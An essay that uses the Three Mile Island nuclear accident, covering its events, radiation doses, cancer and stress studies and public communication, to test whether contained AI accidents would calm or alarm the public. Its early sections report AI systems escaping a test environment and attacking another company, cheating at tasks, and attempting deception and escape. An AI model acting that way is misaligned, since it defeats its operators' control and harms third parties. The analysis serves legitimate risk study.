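# Three Mile Island: Why a Contained Accident Caused Lasting Alarm, and Whether an AI Outbreak Could Do the Same

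## What is the inoculation hypothesis, and what would count against it?

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, one of its two reactors, TMI-2, lost cooling and part of its fuel melted. Almost all of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the accident caused no known deaths. It is still the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. It changed how the US government regulates reactors, and many people remember it as the moment the country turned against nuclear energy.

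The lasting alarm is odd because the accident did so little physical harm. American roads kill tens of thousands of people a year without causing anything like the same alarm. The public might instead have concluded that a town can survive a meltdown, since the building around the reactor held and the neighbors went home.

The inoculation hypothesis is the claim that small, survivable accidents with a technology make the public less alarmed about its larger dangers. In this form it comes from the debate about artificial intelligence, where Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI would be uncontrollable, used it in a 2024 paper to argue against causing AI failures on purpose. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the idea of a "fire alarm" for AI well known. As Katja Grace (2021) explains it, people sitting in a smoky room tell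 each other that it looks fine because nobody wants to seem panicky, and an alarm lets them all leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AI, so somebody who agreed with him might want to create one by arranging a small disaster. Yampolskiy argues that this would backfire by making people less worried about AI.

Yampolskiy explains his reasoning most clearly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024. He argues that AI failures have always been in proportion to what the system can do. A spell checker misspells a word, for example, and a tic-tac-toe program loses a game it should have drawn. He concludes that the accidents before a catastrophe will be much smaller than the catastrophe itself. If one of them kills 12 people, others will point out that everyone else is still here and that smoking kills far more. Work will continue, and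 people will treat the accident as evidence that AI accidents are tolerable, which is why he says such accidents "kind of serve like vaccines".

Fridman immediately disagreed, because he thought it mattered how the people died. The public might weigh deaths from heavier use of automation against the benefits, as it does with cars, but he thought it would react differently to even a single death caused by an AI system that set out to kill. Neither man had data on how people respond to these two kinds of death. Yampolskiy has collected examples of AI accidents for years, but they only record what the machines got wrong.

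### The theory behind the metaphor

The vaccine comparison is much older in psychology. William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961 to explain how people come to resist persuasion. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that a person who meets a weakened argument against a belief builds up defenses against stronger arguments later. This happens through threat, which means noticing that the belief is open to attack, and refutation in advance, which means working out answers before the stronger arguments come. Giving people more reasons for what they already think protects them less well. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed the effect across many topics and found that the resistance carried over to counterarguments the treatment had never mentioned. Psychologists have since used the method against misinformation, calling it "prebunking".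 In one field experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos with weakened examples of manipulation, and those who watched became better at recognizing it.

If we apply McGuire's theory to accidents, the protected belief would be that the technology is safe enough, and the accident would be the weakened attack on it. But someone, perhaps a company spokesman or a government official, would have to supply the refutation, or people would have to infer it from the fact that life goes on. Without a believable refutation, the theory gives little reason to expect immunity. McGuire's evidence also comes mostly from experiments and concerns arguments, not accidents, so it makes the inoculation hypothesis somewhat plausible but does not directly support it.

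The LessWrong post *A possible AI-inoculation due to early "robot uprising"* uses the metaphor in the opposite sense. It describes an early AI system of roughly human ability that does a lot of damage but probably does not wipe out all human life. If the event is devastating enough, attitudes may change, and governments may bring in safety measures that they would otherwise have refused. The smaller disaster would then help protect society from a larger one, whereas in Yampolskiy's version it makes society immune to worrying about the danger.

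### Two ways an accident could calm people

People might learn from an accident that the danger is survivable. This is Yampolskiy's route, and it is reasonable, since anyone who had assumed that a meltdown kills thousands should lower that estimate after one that kills nobody. But the same accident also gives people evidence about how often meltdowns happen. Worry depends roughly on *p*, the chance that people give to an accident, and *h*, the harm they expect if it happens. Suppose an accident makes people think meltdowns are five times as likely and half as harmful. Then *p* × *h* is two and a half times what it was, and they have good reason to be more worried. For the hypothesis to hold by this route, *h* has to fall by a larger factor than *p* rises. A low death toll doesn't guarantee this, because both changes depend on what people take the accident to mean.

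The other route is normalization, in which repeated incidents come to seem ordinary and people stop paying attention, even if they still believe the worst case would be just as bad. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a version of this in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, others correctly dismiss it, and the alarm is then hard to raise again even when the technology justifies it. They write that AI systems have already made feeble attempts to deceive people and to escape, and that researchers are now "inoculated against concern". *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) uses the older metaphor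 of frog boiling. One of its examples is the use of drones to drop tear gas, which caused regional outrage in 2018 and again in 2024 but no lasting response.

The two routes call for different evidence, because a single accident can teach people that a danger is survivable, but it takes a run of incidents to make them bored with it. Three Mile Island was one large event, so it is a fair test of Yampolskiy's route but a poor one of normalization. Lemoine's case is even less comparable, since it was a false alarm and harmed nobody.

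### The rival idea

The opposing idea is the warning shot, a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of catastrophe, that leads people to act against a larger danger. Writers on AI differ over how much action an event must prompt to qualify. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, from 2024, requires more than half of policymakers to want to stop AI development. Three Mile Island would almost certainly fail the nuclear equivalent of that test, since most American reactors kept running. The looser definition is more useful here because it includes partial responses such as new rules, new inspectors or a halt to construction.

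The inoculation hypothesis is about alarm, while a warning shot also requires action, so the two ideas are not exact opposites. The public may be frightened without the government acting, and a regulator may rewrite its rules after an accident that most voters have forgotten. Evidence that the public became more alarmed after 1979 would therefore count against the inoculation hypothesis without showing that the accident was a warning shot.

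### AI outbreaks, and what it means to contain one

An AI outbreak is an episode in which AI systems run, and perhaps copy themselves, outside their operators' control, regardless of motive. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Headlines called the system "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to the word in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) because the system had a task and cheated to complete it. The incident was an AI outbreak whether or not "rogue" is the right word. The immediate consequences were limited, and within days many people called it a warning shot. Under the definition of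 a warning shot given above, that was a forecast, since nobody could yet know what the response would be.

A contained accident is one whose physical harm is stopped before it becomes large, whatever its social effects, so it can still frighten a whole country. At Three Mile Island, part of the containment was a steel and concrete building. An AI outbreak has no such building around it, so containing one means finding the systems and shutting them down before they do much damage. The appendix to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* distinguishes a near miss, in which somebody catches a system in the act of copying itself out, from an escape, in which AI systems operate independently with their own money and computing power. A contained outbreak falls between the two, because the systems get out but somebody then stops them.

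Such an episode could still be major. One commenter on the "robot uprising" post imagines an AI that spreads to a large share of the world's computers and uses them to work on some trivial optimization problem. Millions of people would lose the use of their machines, but nobody would die. The physical harm would be contained, yet the episode would be hard to ignore and hard to declare over. Technicians can measure radiation at a plant fence, but a copy of an AI model is a file that can sit unused on a disk where nobody thinks to look.

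### Four tests

Three Mile Island is a counterexample to the inoculation hypothesis only if alarm rose after the accident and stayed up, the accident caused the rise, and the alarm was about accidents larger than the one that had just happened.

Showing that alarm rose requires surveys that asked the public the same question before and after March 1979. Heavy news coverage does not prove it, because newspapers can write about little else for a week without changing their readers' opinions.

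Yampolskiy compares a contained accident to a vaccine, which he says makes the body a little sick. If he is right, we would expect a short fright followed by a return to calm, so a jump in the polls in April 1979 proves very little. To count against him, alarm would have to be above its old level years later. This can be checked over the seven years before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which did kill people and makes any later opinion hard to attribute to Three Mile Island.

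Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. Opposition to nuclear power was already growing in the 1970s, so any further rise after the accident may have had nothing to do with it. The industry's troubles also had other possible causes, including cost. A break in the trend at the time of the accident would be better evidence.

The inoculation hypothesis is a claim about larger dangers, so it matters what people were alarmed about. People near Harrisburg could be furious with the plant's owner, or afraid of what they had breathed in, without thinking a worse accident any more likely somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same problem for AI in *Will there be warning shots?*, where they suggest that a disaster caused by a fairly stupid system might do nothing to turn people against superintelligence. For nuclear power, the best evidence would be people's answers when asked directly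 whether a worse accident was likely. Opposition to building new plants is also evidence, but weaker.

If Three Mile Island passes all four, how much that proves depends on how strongly the hypothesis is stated. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that small accidents *always* lower alarm, but it would barely weaken the claim that they *usually* do, and Yampolskiy's phrasing sounds more like the weaker claim. Responses to disaster vary a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts and led NASA to fix its spacecraft, with COVID, after which risky research on making viruses more dangerous went on largely as before. Neither was a contained accident like Three Mile Island, so neither counts for or against the hypothesis.

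Three Mile Island is also a biased choice of test case, because people still discuss it only because it caused alarm. An industrial accident in 1979 that didn't worry the public would have left few polls or books, and nobody would now propose it as a test. Even if nine in ten small accidents calmed people down, the tenth would still be the famous one. So if Three Mile Island clearly counts against the hypothesis, it would show that contained accidents can alarm people, but not how often they do. It would also make it worth asking what was different about this one.

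## What happened at Three Mile Island, and how much harm did it do?

A nuclear power station boils water and uses the steam to turn a turbine. Like about two-thirds of American reactors at the time, TMI-2 was a pressurized-water reactor, which means it had two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, pumps pushed about 90,000 gallons a minute through the core, where about a hundred tons of uranium sat inside 36,816 thin metal rods. The water came out at roughly 600 degrees Fahrenheit but stayed liquid because it was at 150 times atmospheric pressure. It then passed through two steam generators, where it heated the water in the secondary loop without mixing with it. That water boiled, drove the turbine, condensed and went round again.

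A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure in the primary loop. It normally held water with a cushion of steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too fast.

Control rods can stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, but the products of fission are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. The fuel therefore needs cooling water long after shutdown. Nearly everything that went wrong at TMI-2 happened after the chain reaction had stopped.

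### From a stuck valve to an uncovered core

*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) reconstructs the morning of the accident almost second by second. Walker was a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, but he says the agency placed no restrictions on him.

At 4 a.m. on March 28, TMI-2 was running at 97 percent of full power. Workers had spent several hours trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies water in the secondary loop. That equipment's pumps stopped, for reasons nobody has established. One second later the main feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators, stopped too, and the turbine shut down. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed, so no water got through. The primary loop could not shed its heat, and its pressure rose. After three seconds the relief valve opened, as its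 designers intended, and after eight seconds the control rods entered the core and ended the chain reaction.

So far the problem was minor. But when the pressure fell again, about 13 seconds into the accident, the relief valve failed to close. For the next two hours and twenty minutes, water needed to cool the core escaped through it.

A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took as confirmation that the valve was shut, but the light showed only whether the valve was getting the electrical signal to open. A gauge on the tank that caught the escaping water might have revealed the leak, but it was behind the seven-foot instrument panels, and nobody walked round to read it while a horn sounded and more than a hundred alarm lights flashed. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

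The water level reading misled them even more. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the core had no water gauge because the vessel around it was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. Operators instead judged the level from the gauge on the pressurizer. With the valve at the top of the pressurizer open, water was surging up through the tank and out, so the gauge showed a high and rising level while the core was losing its coolant.

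About two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling system started automatically and began adding roughly a thousand gallons of water a minute, enough to replace what was escaping. The operators saw this as a threat because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. Without its cushion of steam, they would lose control of the pressure. At four and a half minutes, the shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, ordered one emergency pump shut off and the other cut back sharply.

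The four big pumps that drove water through the core were still running, which kept the fuel cool for a while. After about an hour, steam forming in the water made the pumps shake so hard that people felt it in the control room. Following their training, the operators switched off two of the pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to protect them. The steam then separated from the water and collected at the top of the vessel, the water level dropped, and the upper part of the fuel was soon dry.

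Walker writes that any one of several actions in the first hundred minutes would have saved the core, including closing the valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone or keeping the main pumps on. At 6:22 Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, concluded from the temperature and pressure readings that the relief valve was at least partly open, and had a backup valve closed. By then about 32,000 gallons had escaped, more than a third of the water in the primary loop. (At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, an operator had caught the same fault after about twenty minutes.)

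The men in the control room were not incompetent. Several had run reactors on navy submarines, and operators at the plant scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing exams. But those exams and the courses behind them dealt mostly with routine tasks and minor faults. In October 1979, the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had appointed to investigate, published its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. It attributed the accident to a combination of human, institutional and mechanical failures, and said that deficient training had left the operators unprepared.

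### A meltdown nobody could see

Without water around it, the fuel reached 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit or more in places. Steam reacted with the metal tubes that held the uranium, bursting them and producing large amounts of hydrogen. The top of the core crumbled, and about half of the core melted.

In 1979, nobody knew how much of the core had melted. The building was too radioactive to enter, and the instruments could not show the shape of the core. Six months after the accident, the Kemeny Commission still found it difficult to say what state the core was in, and it discussed a full fuel-melting accident as something that might have happened if events had gone differently. According to the NRC, people first entered the building in July 1980, and workers took the top off the reactor vessel in July 1984. They began removing fuel in October 1985 and finished in January 1990. Engineers learned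 the extent of the melting only during this work.

The delay makes it harder to use Three Mile Island to test Yampolskiy's argument. In 1979 the public could not learn that a meltdown was survivable, because as far as anyone knew there had not been one. People could just as easily conclude that the country had narrowly avoided a meltdown, which is much less comforting. By the time the facts were available, most of the seven years before Chernobyl had passed.

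### What held and what escaped

The molten fuel never got out of the pressure vessel, which had steel walls nine inches thick. The containment building around the vessel kept in most of the radioactive material that had escaped with the water. By 9 a.m. on the first morning, the radiation inside the building was about 6,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) an hour. A sudden dose of 600 to 1,000 rads kills almost anyone, so a person inside would have received a fatal dose in ten minutes or less. Doses to the public are usually given in millirem, and for gamma rays one rad equals 1,000 millirem. The highest reading Walker reports outside the plant that day was 7 millirem an hour, nearly a million times lower than the level inside the building.

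The building was not completely isolated, though, because during normal operation pipes carried some of the primary water to an auxiliary building next door for cleaning and then back again. The equipment there was not designed for water full of fission products. It leaked, and radioactive gas escaped through the ventilation stack. Most of the gas was xenon, which is almost chemically inert and so does not build up in the body as radioactive iodine does. Only small amounts of iodine escaped.

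The Kemeny Commission assessed how close the accident came to disaster by asking what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong. Its staff calculated that even if the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel, the containment building and the bedrock under it would very probably have held back most of the radioactivity. They had not checked how well the doors or the openings for pipes and cables would have survived, or allowed for more operator mistakes, and they said they could not be certain. The commissioners wrote that, whatever worse could have happened, the accident "had already gone too far to make ...".

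The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem from the accident. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural background radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year, so the average dose equaled three or four days of background radiation. The most anyone at the site boundary could have received was under 100 millirem, less than a year's background radiation.

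Doses were higher close to the plant. Researchers estimated the dose for each resident within five miles, using where people lived and when they came and went in the ten days after the accident. The average was about 10 millirem, and the largest estimates reached 170. That is above the NRC's maximum for somebody at the fence, so the official numbers are not fully consistent, but both doses are far below what would make people ill.

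### Did the accident cause cancer?

In one example projection from the Kemeny Commission, the radiation would eventually cause 0.7 cancer deaths among the 2 million people within 50 miles. That estimate implies about a 50 percent chance that the accident causes no cancer deaths, a 35 percent chance that it causes one and a 12 percent chance that it causes two. About 325,000 of the same people would die of cancer anyway, and that figure could be off by 1,000 in either direction, so no study could detect one extra death.

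The projection depends on the dose estimates, which some residents did not believe. People near the plant reported reddened skin, hair loss, vomiting, a metallic taste and the deaths of pets, and a local survey found what looked like a cluster of cancer deaths. A court-ordered public health fund asked Columbia University to investigate. In *Cancer near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant*, Hatch, Beyea and colleagues (1990) used hospital records to identify 5,493 cancers between 1975 and 1985 among the 159,684 people living within ten miles. They divided the area into 69 tracts, modeled how wind and terrain had spread the releases, and compared each tract's cancer rate with its estimated exposure.

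The researchers found no clear effect on the cancers they considered most likely to respond to radiation. Adult leukemia and childhood cancers as a group showed no link with the accident, and the figure for childhood leukemia was based on four cases. Lung cancer and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma were more common where exposure from the accident was higher. But both were also more common where exposure to the plant's ordinary emissions was higher, and lung cancer also rose with natural background radiation. This suggests that the tracts differed in some other way, and the team had only indirect information about who smoked.

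Wing, Richardson and colleagues at Chapel Hill in North Carolina then reanalyzed the data and reached a very different conclusion in *A Re-Analysis of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, published in 1997. They adjusted for differences in cancer rates that existed before the accident, removed duplicate records and left out 1975, when the count was incomplete. In the most exposed tracts they found 112 cancers in 1981–85, where their model predicted about 75. In the tracts with no estimated exposure they found 62, about a third fewer than predicted. Leukemia rose most steeply with estimated exposure, from about half the expected number of cases at zero exposure to about four times the expected number at the highest. The group concluded that the doses must have been far higher than the government and industry had estimated, and that the residents' symptoms were real radiation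 injuries.

Hatch, Susser and Beyea (1997), in *Comments on "A reevaluation of cancer incidence near the Three Mile Island"*, replied that Wing and colleagues had offered a new interpretation but no new findings. The two groups' figures for the original analysis were identical apart from rounding, but they disagreed about dose. Hatch and colleagues said they had taken the possibility of large unmeasured releases seriously until readings from radiation badges placed around the plant ruled it out. Wing and colleagues objected that a court order had restricted the use of worst-case dose estimates and had given the nuclear insurers' technical analyst a say in the dose studies. Hatch and colleagues answered that no court had limited their model.

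On one point of logic I think the critics were right, or would be if their argument stopped there.

 

*Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities* argues that researchers who take the official doses as given can never attribute a visible rise in cancer to the accident. At those doses, standard risk estimates predict an increase of less than 0.05 percent, or fewer than three of all 5,493 cases in the Columbia study. But this only shows that it was an open question whether the accident raised cancer rates, and other evidence has to settle it.

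Most of that evidence is against high doses. Wing and colleagues cite chromosome tests that imply doses of 60,000 to 90,000 millirem in people who reported symptoms, hundreds of times the highest official estimate. According to Hatch and colleagues, those tests covered 29 people, and the symptoms did not fit even the worst-case releases. An early rise in cancer is also hard to attribute to radiation because most tumors it causes take decades to appear, though Wing and colleagues suggest that damage to the immune system could act faster. Cancer diagnoses may have risen early because worried people went to the doctor more often. *Cancer rates after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident* (Hatch, Wallenstein and colleagues, 1991) found that cancer near the plant increased in 1982, stayed up for another year and then declined, and that modeled emissions did not account for this pattern.

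A longer study by Talbott and colleagues (2003) at the University of Pittsburgh followed individual residents through 1998. It traced 32,135 people whom Pennsylvania's health department had interviewed soon after the accident, when it reached over 93 percent of those living within five miles. Overall death rates were 8 percent higher for white men and 17 percent higher for white women than in the three surrounding counties, mostly because of heart disease. There were too few other residents to analyze. Deaths from cancer as a whole were close to normal. If radiation had caused the extra deaths, they should have been concentrated among people with the highest doses, but the largest excess was in the group with the lowest. However, men with higher maximum doses had about two and a half times the risk of dying from cancers of the blood and lymph system. The researchers tested many combinations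 without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two such results could be due to chance.

Some doubt remains about leukemia. *Cancer incidence among residents of the Three Mile Island accident area* (2011) used the same registry to study new cancers between 1982 and 1995, and found no overall increase with dose. Leukemia risk did rise among men, by 36 percent for every 10 millirem of likely exposure, but there was no such link among women. Ten millirem is about a month of natural background radiation, so it is hard to believe it could have so large an effect. A 2020 paper, *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry*, defends the minority view that some residents received nearly 100,000 millirem.

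Taken together, the studies show that the accident is very unlikely to have caused many cancer deaths. They cannot distinguish no deaths from one or two, and no future study is likely to.

### Stress, and how long it lasted

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident's most serious effect on health was severe mental stress, which was worst among people within five miles of the plant and families with preschool children. It called the stress "short-lived", but it was writing about seven months after the accident and could not have known whether any of the stress would last longer than that.

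Later researchers found that the stress lasted for years in some people. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* (Oe, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies that followed people after Three Mile Island. In the earliest, demoralization fell between the first and second months, which fits the commission's view, but later results were inconsistent. *A Comparative Analysis of Two Community Stressors' Long-Term Mental Health Effects* (Dew, Bromet and Schulberg, 1987) compared women near the plant with similar women in communities that had suffered mass layoffs. Both groups had raised symptoms in the first year, by similar amounts, and both still had them two to three and a half years later. The symptoms were mostly too mild for a psychiatric diagnosis. The women near the plant had them even though the accident gave people there, on average,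 about a month's worth of natural background radiation.

Layoffs also made some of the comparisons less reliable. Several studies compared people near the plant with people in western Pennsylvania towns, where distress rose a few years after the accident. In one study, distress rose among the women there because their husbands had lost their jobs. A shrinking gap in distress between the two groups therefore doesn't prove that the people near the plant had recovered.

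TMI-1, the undamaged reactor next door, restarted six and a half years after the accident, so researchers could see whether the old worries remained. *Mental health effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor restart* reports that symptoms rose among mothers of young children. The women most affected had suffered from depression or anxiety after the accident, already had symptoms before the restart, or believed they were personally at risk. Another study in Oe and colleagues' review found no increase in physical complaints between one month before the restart and two months after it, although residents near the plant had more complaints than the comparison group at both times.

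Accounts differ on when the distress ended. *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies* reports that anxiety and demoralization stayed elevated for six years and returned to normal only after ten. One study that Oe and colleagues reviewed found that the more distressed mothers got worse again around the tenth anniversary. In the one study that tracked individual patterns over time, most people had few symptoms, so only a minority had lasting distress.

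The inoculation hypothesis predicts that surviving the accident would calm people, but it did not calm that minority. Their worries were local, however, and studies of them cannot show whether Americans elsewhere became more afraid of nuclear accidents.

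## How did the accident become a five-day public emergency?

The core melted on Wednesday morning, and by 8 p.m. a pump was again pushing water through what remained of it. Yet about four in five of the people who fled left on Friday or over the weekend, when the reactor was more stable than it had been on Wednesday. They left largely because of what officials told them, which was often wrong. The NRC taped its commissioners' meetings that week, so Walker can compare what officials said in public with what they knew at the time.

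### Two days of reassurance

At 6:56 a.m. on Wednesday, a supervisor at TMI-2 declared a site emergency. Less than half an hour later the station manager declared a general emergency, which meant that the public might be at serious risk from radiation. Reporters first heard about the accident from "Captain Dave", a traffic reporter for a Harrisburg pop station, who had picked up a police notice on his citizens band radio. His news director phoned the plant, and the switchboard put him through to the control room by mistake. Somebody there told him they had a problem and couldn't talk. Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), the utility that ran the plant, then assured him that the public was in no danger, and he broadcast the story at 8:25.

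Met Ed first announced that a malfunction would put the plant out of service for about a week. Its next statement, drafted at about 8:30, added that nobody had recorded "significant levels of radiation" and that the company expected none outside the plant. The press staff in Reading knew little about the state of the reactor, but the people in the control room already knew that radiation inside the containment building was extremely high. An executive of Met Ed's parent company complained the next day that the statement had substantially played down the accident.

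Richard Thornburgh, who had been governor of Pennsylvania for only a few weeks, put his lieutenant governor, William Scranton III, in charge of finding out what was going on. Late that morning Scranton told reporters that everything was under control and that nobody had detected any increase in radiation. Minutes later William Dornsife, the only nuclear engineer the state employed, said that Met Ed had found radioactive iodine across the river in Goldsboro. He had heard this just before the press conference and had not had time to tell Scranton. The iodine report was wrong, but state teams soon measured slightly raised radiation as far away as Harrisburg. Met Ed's office in Reading was still denying that any radiation had left the site.

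That afternoon Scranton told reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe". With this remark the state, rather than Met Ed, came closest to retracting the first day's statements.

The NRC did little better. Before it issued a press release that afternoon, Commissioner Richard Kennedy objected that the draft used the word "accident" twice, and his colleagues agreed to take one out. Most of the radiation outside the plant came from gas leaking out of the auxiliary building, but the release attributed it mainly to rays passing through the four-foot concrete walls of the containment building. Walker points out that the mistake made weak radiation sound much worse than it was, and one New York tabloid mentioned the four-foot walls in its headline.

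By then several engineers had guessed that the core was uncovered. At about 4 p.m. Victor Stello, an NRC reactor specialist in Bethesda, Maryland, phoned the plant and urged the operators to add more water. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, had reached the same conclusion. But they could not be sure, and they deferred to the people at the site, who presumably knew more. At 10 p.m. two NRC inspectors, James Higgins and Charles Gallina, told reporters in Harrisburg that there was no significant damage to the core and no sign of human error. Neither had experience explaining reactors to the press, and one of their colleagues in Bethesda said he would like to strangle whoever had made the statement.

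On Thursday Jack Herbein, a Met Ed vice president, told more than a hundred reporters that at most 1 percent of the fuel had been damaged. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC chairman, gave a congressional subcommittee about the same figure. Hendrie believed his estimate because he thought a larger failure would have released more than the small amounts of gas instruments had found.

The first advice to leave came from outside the government. Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, flew in on Thursday and said that pregnant women and small children should leave. Other scientists had long disputed his claims about low doses of radiation, but a local disc jockey followed the story with comments that sounded like an official order. Frightened people began phoning the station, the plant and the hospitals. At 5:15 p.m. Thornburgh responded to Sternglass, saying there was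 no cause for alarm, even for pregnant women and small children.

Gallina then told the same press conference that "the danger is over for people off site". This worried Thornburgh and Scranton, because neither believed it. At about 10 p.m. Higgins phoned the governor's office to report that the first sample of cooling water from the reactor had measured 1,000 rads an hour. The core was in much worse shape than he and Gallina had suggested.

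The public did not know this yet. The Associated Press and NBC polled area residents that night, after two days of mostly comforting statements. They found that 48 percent were very or somewhat concerned about their safety, and 49 percent were not very concerned or not concerned at all.

### The 1,200-millirem reading

At 7:10 on Friday morning, the operators opened a valve to relieve gas pressure in the system that supplied water to the core. They knew some radioactive gas would escape through the ventilation stack, but they did not make their plan clear to the state or the NRC. At about 8 a.m. a company helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour 130 feet above the stack. The reading at the edge of the site was 14 millirem an hour. Shorter releases on Thursday had produced readings at least as high above the stack without causing worrying levels on the ground.

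The number reached state officials in garbled form. James Floyd, a supervisor at TMI-2, worried that the valve might stick open and called to ask whether the state was ready to move people. He later insisted he had described a controlled release, but the state emergency agency official who spoke to him wrote down "uncontrolled release". By the time the news got to Scranton, the radiation was said to have come from the cooling tower.

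At the NRC's emergency center in Bethesda, the misunderstanding depended on a coincidence. Staff there had heard, wrongly, that the plant was about to vent gas continuously. One of them, Lake Barrett, quickly estimated that this would produce 1,200 millirem an hour at ground level by the plant's north gate. At almost the same moment, someone called from Harrisburg to ask about a reading of 1,200 millirem at the plant. According to Walker, senior staff assumed somebody had measured that level off the site and did not check with their own people at Three Mile Island.

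Harold Denton, who directed the NRC office responsible for reactor safety, agreed with his colleagues that the state should evacuate residents. In written answers to a Senate committee a few months later, Denton (1979) recalled that he had known the helicopter took the reading in the plume near the plant, but had doubted whether anyone could prevent further releases. He acknowledged that he had considered only the radiation and not the danger of moving people who were old or ill.

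At about 9:15 NRC official Harold Collins phoned the state emergency agency and recommended moving people up to ten miles downwind. The agency's director suggested starting with five. *The Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Fabrikant, 1982) reports instead that the NRC ordered everybody within 20 miles to leave, although Fabrikant had worked on the Kemeny Commission's study of the accident's psychological effects. Walker's account is more reliable because it quotes the conversation, and the NRC had no power to order an evacuation.

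The emergency director of Dauphin County, which includes Harrisburg, said on the radio that an evacuation might be necessary, and phone traffic in the area rose to about six times normal. The state's radiation experts were furious, because they knew that levels on the ground were low. Thornburgh had never heard of Collins and refused to act on his word, so he phoned Hendrie to find out what the NRC thought. Hendrie had just told the other commissioners that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". While Hendrie and Thornburgh were talking, each heard that the readings were falling. Hendrie dropped his staff's recommendation and suggested that people downwind stay indoors for a while. The governor's press secretary extended this advice to everyone within ten miles. At about 11:20 a civil defense siren went off in Harrisburg, apparently by accident.

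Hendrie soon called back and told Thornburgh that nobody really knew what was going on at the plant, and that if his own wife were pregnant he would get her out. At 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed 23 schools. He said radiation was no higher than the day before, but more might be released.

This must have bewildered residents. Nineteen hours earlier the governor had told the same women and children that they had no reason to worry. The radiation was no higher now, but he was giving them the advice he had rejected when it came from Sternglass. Officials had lost confidence in their own understanding of the reactor, which was a good reason to be careful but not a reassuring one.

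Later that afternoon a reporter in Bethesda asked two NRC officials whether the plant could melt down. They said it was possible but unlikely. No official had told the press this before, and within minutes the news agency United Press International was reporting "the ultimate risk of a meltdown". At about the same time, Hendrie told Thornburgh he put the chance at perhaps 1 percent. The NRC issued a statement that there was no imminent danger of a meltdown, although one had already happened two days earlier.

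### A bubble that could not explode

About a thousand cubic feet of hydrogen from the damaged fuel had collected at the top of the reactor vessel. At first, engineers feared that this bubble would expand, push the water down and uncover the core again. They worried less about an explosion, because hydrogen needs oxygen to burn. On Friday afternoon Hendrie told Thornburgh that there was no oxygen in the vessel and that the chance of an explosion was close to zero.

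He was right, but he soon began to doubt it. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and Hendrie wondered whether enough oxygen might build up to make the bubble flammable. His rough calculations worried him. At 2 a.m. on Saturday he phoned Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, to make sure the staff were working on the problem.

Mattson's staff consulted national laboratories, universities and companies. As Walker explains, they mostly asked how fast oxygen would accumulate and how much would be dangerous, without asking whether it could accumulate at all. With so much hydrogen in the vessel, any oxygen would have combined with it and turned back into water. On Saturday the experts estimated that, at worst, the bubble might become flammable in two or three days. By Sunday morning, Mattson and three colleagues had agreed that the bubble contained 5 percent oxygen, which was enough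 for it to burn, that it was gaining another 1 percent a day, and that it would be explosive at 11 or 12 percent. Even by these figures, which were quite wrong, the bubble was about six days from becoming explosive.

The public heard something more frightening. On Saturday afternoon Hendrie told reporters that an explosion was a concern, though not an immediate one, and that it might be prudent to evacuate people 10 to 20 miles downwind. Stan Benjamin of the Associated Press followed up with a story that the bubble showed signs of becoming potentially explosive, quoting an unnamed NRC source who said it could reach a "critical point" within two days. The story blurred the difference between a mixture that could burn and one that could explode. But when Benjamin read it to two NRC officials in Bethesda, they agreed that it accurately reported what their colleagues had said.

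The first bulletin went out at 8:23 p.m., without most of the qualifications in the full story. Harrisburg radio stations read it, and television channels ran it across the bottom of the screen. About twenty reporters rushed into the office of the governor's press secretary to ask whether they should leave town. According to the Kemeny Commission, calls about the bubble flooded county emergency offices all night, when the state had almost stopped sending those offices useful information.

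The word "hydrogen" probably added to the alarm by making some people think of a hydrogen bomb, though nobody knows how many people near the plant did. A failed nuclear plant can't cause a massive nuclear explosion, but 66 percent of respondents in a Harris survey that April believed it could.

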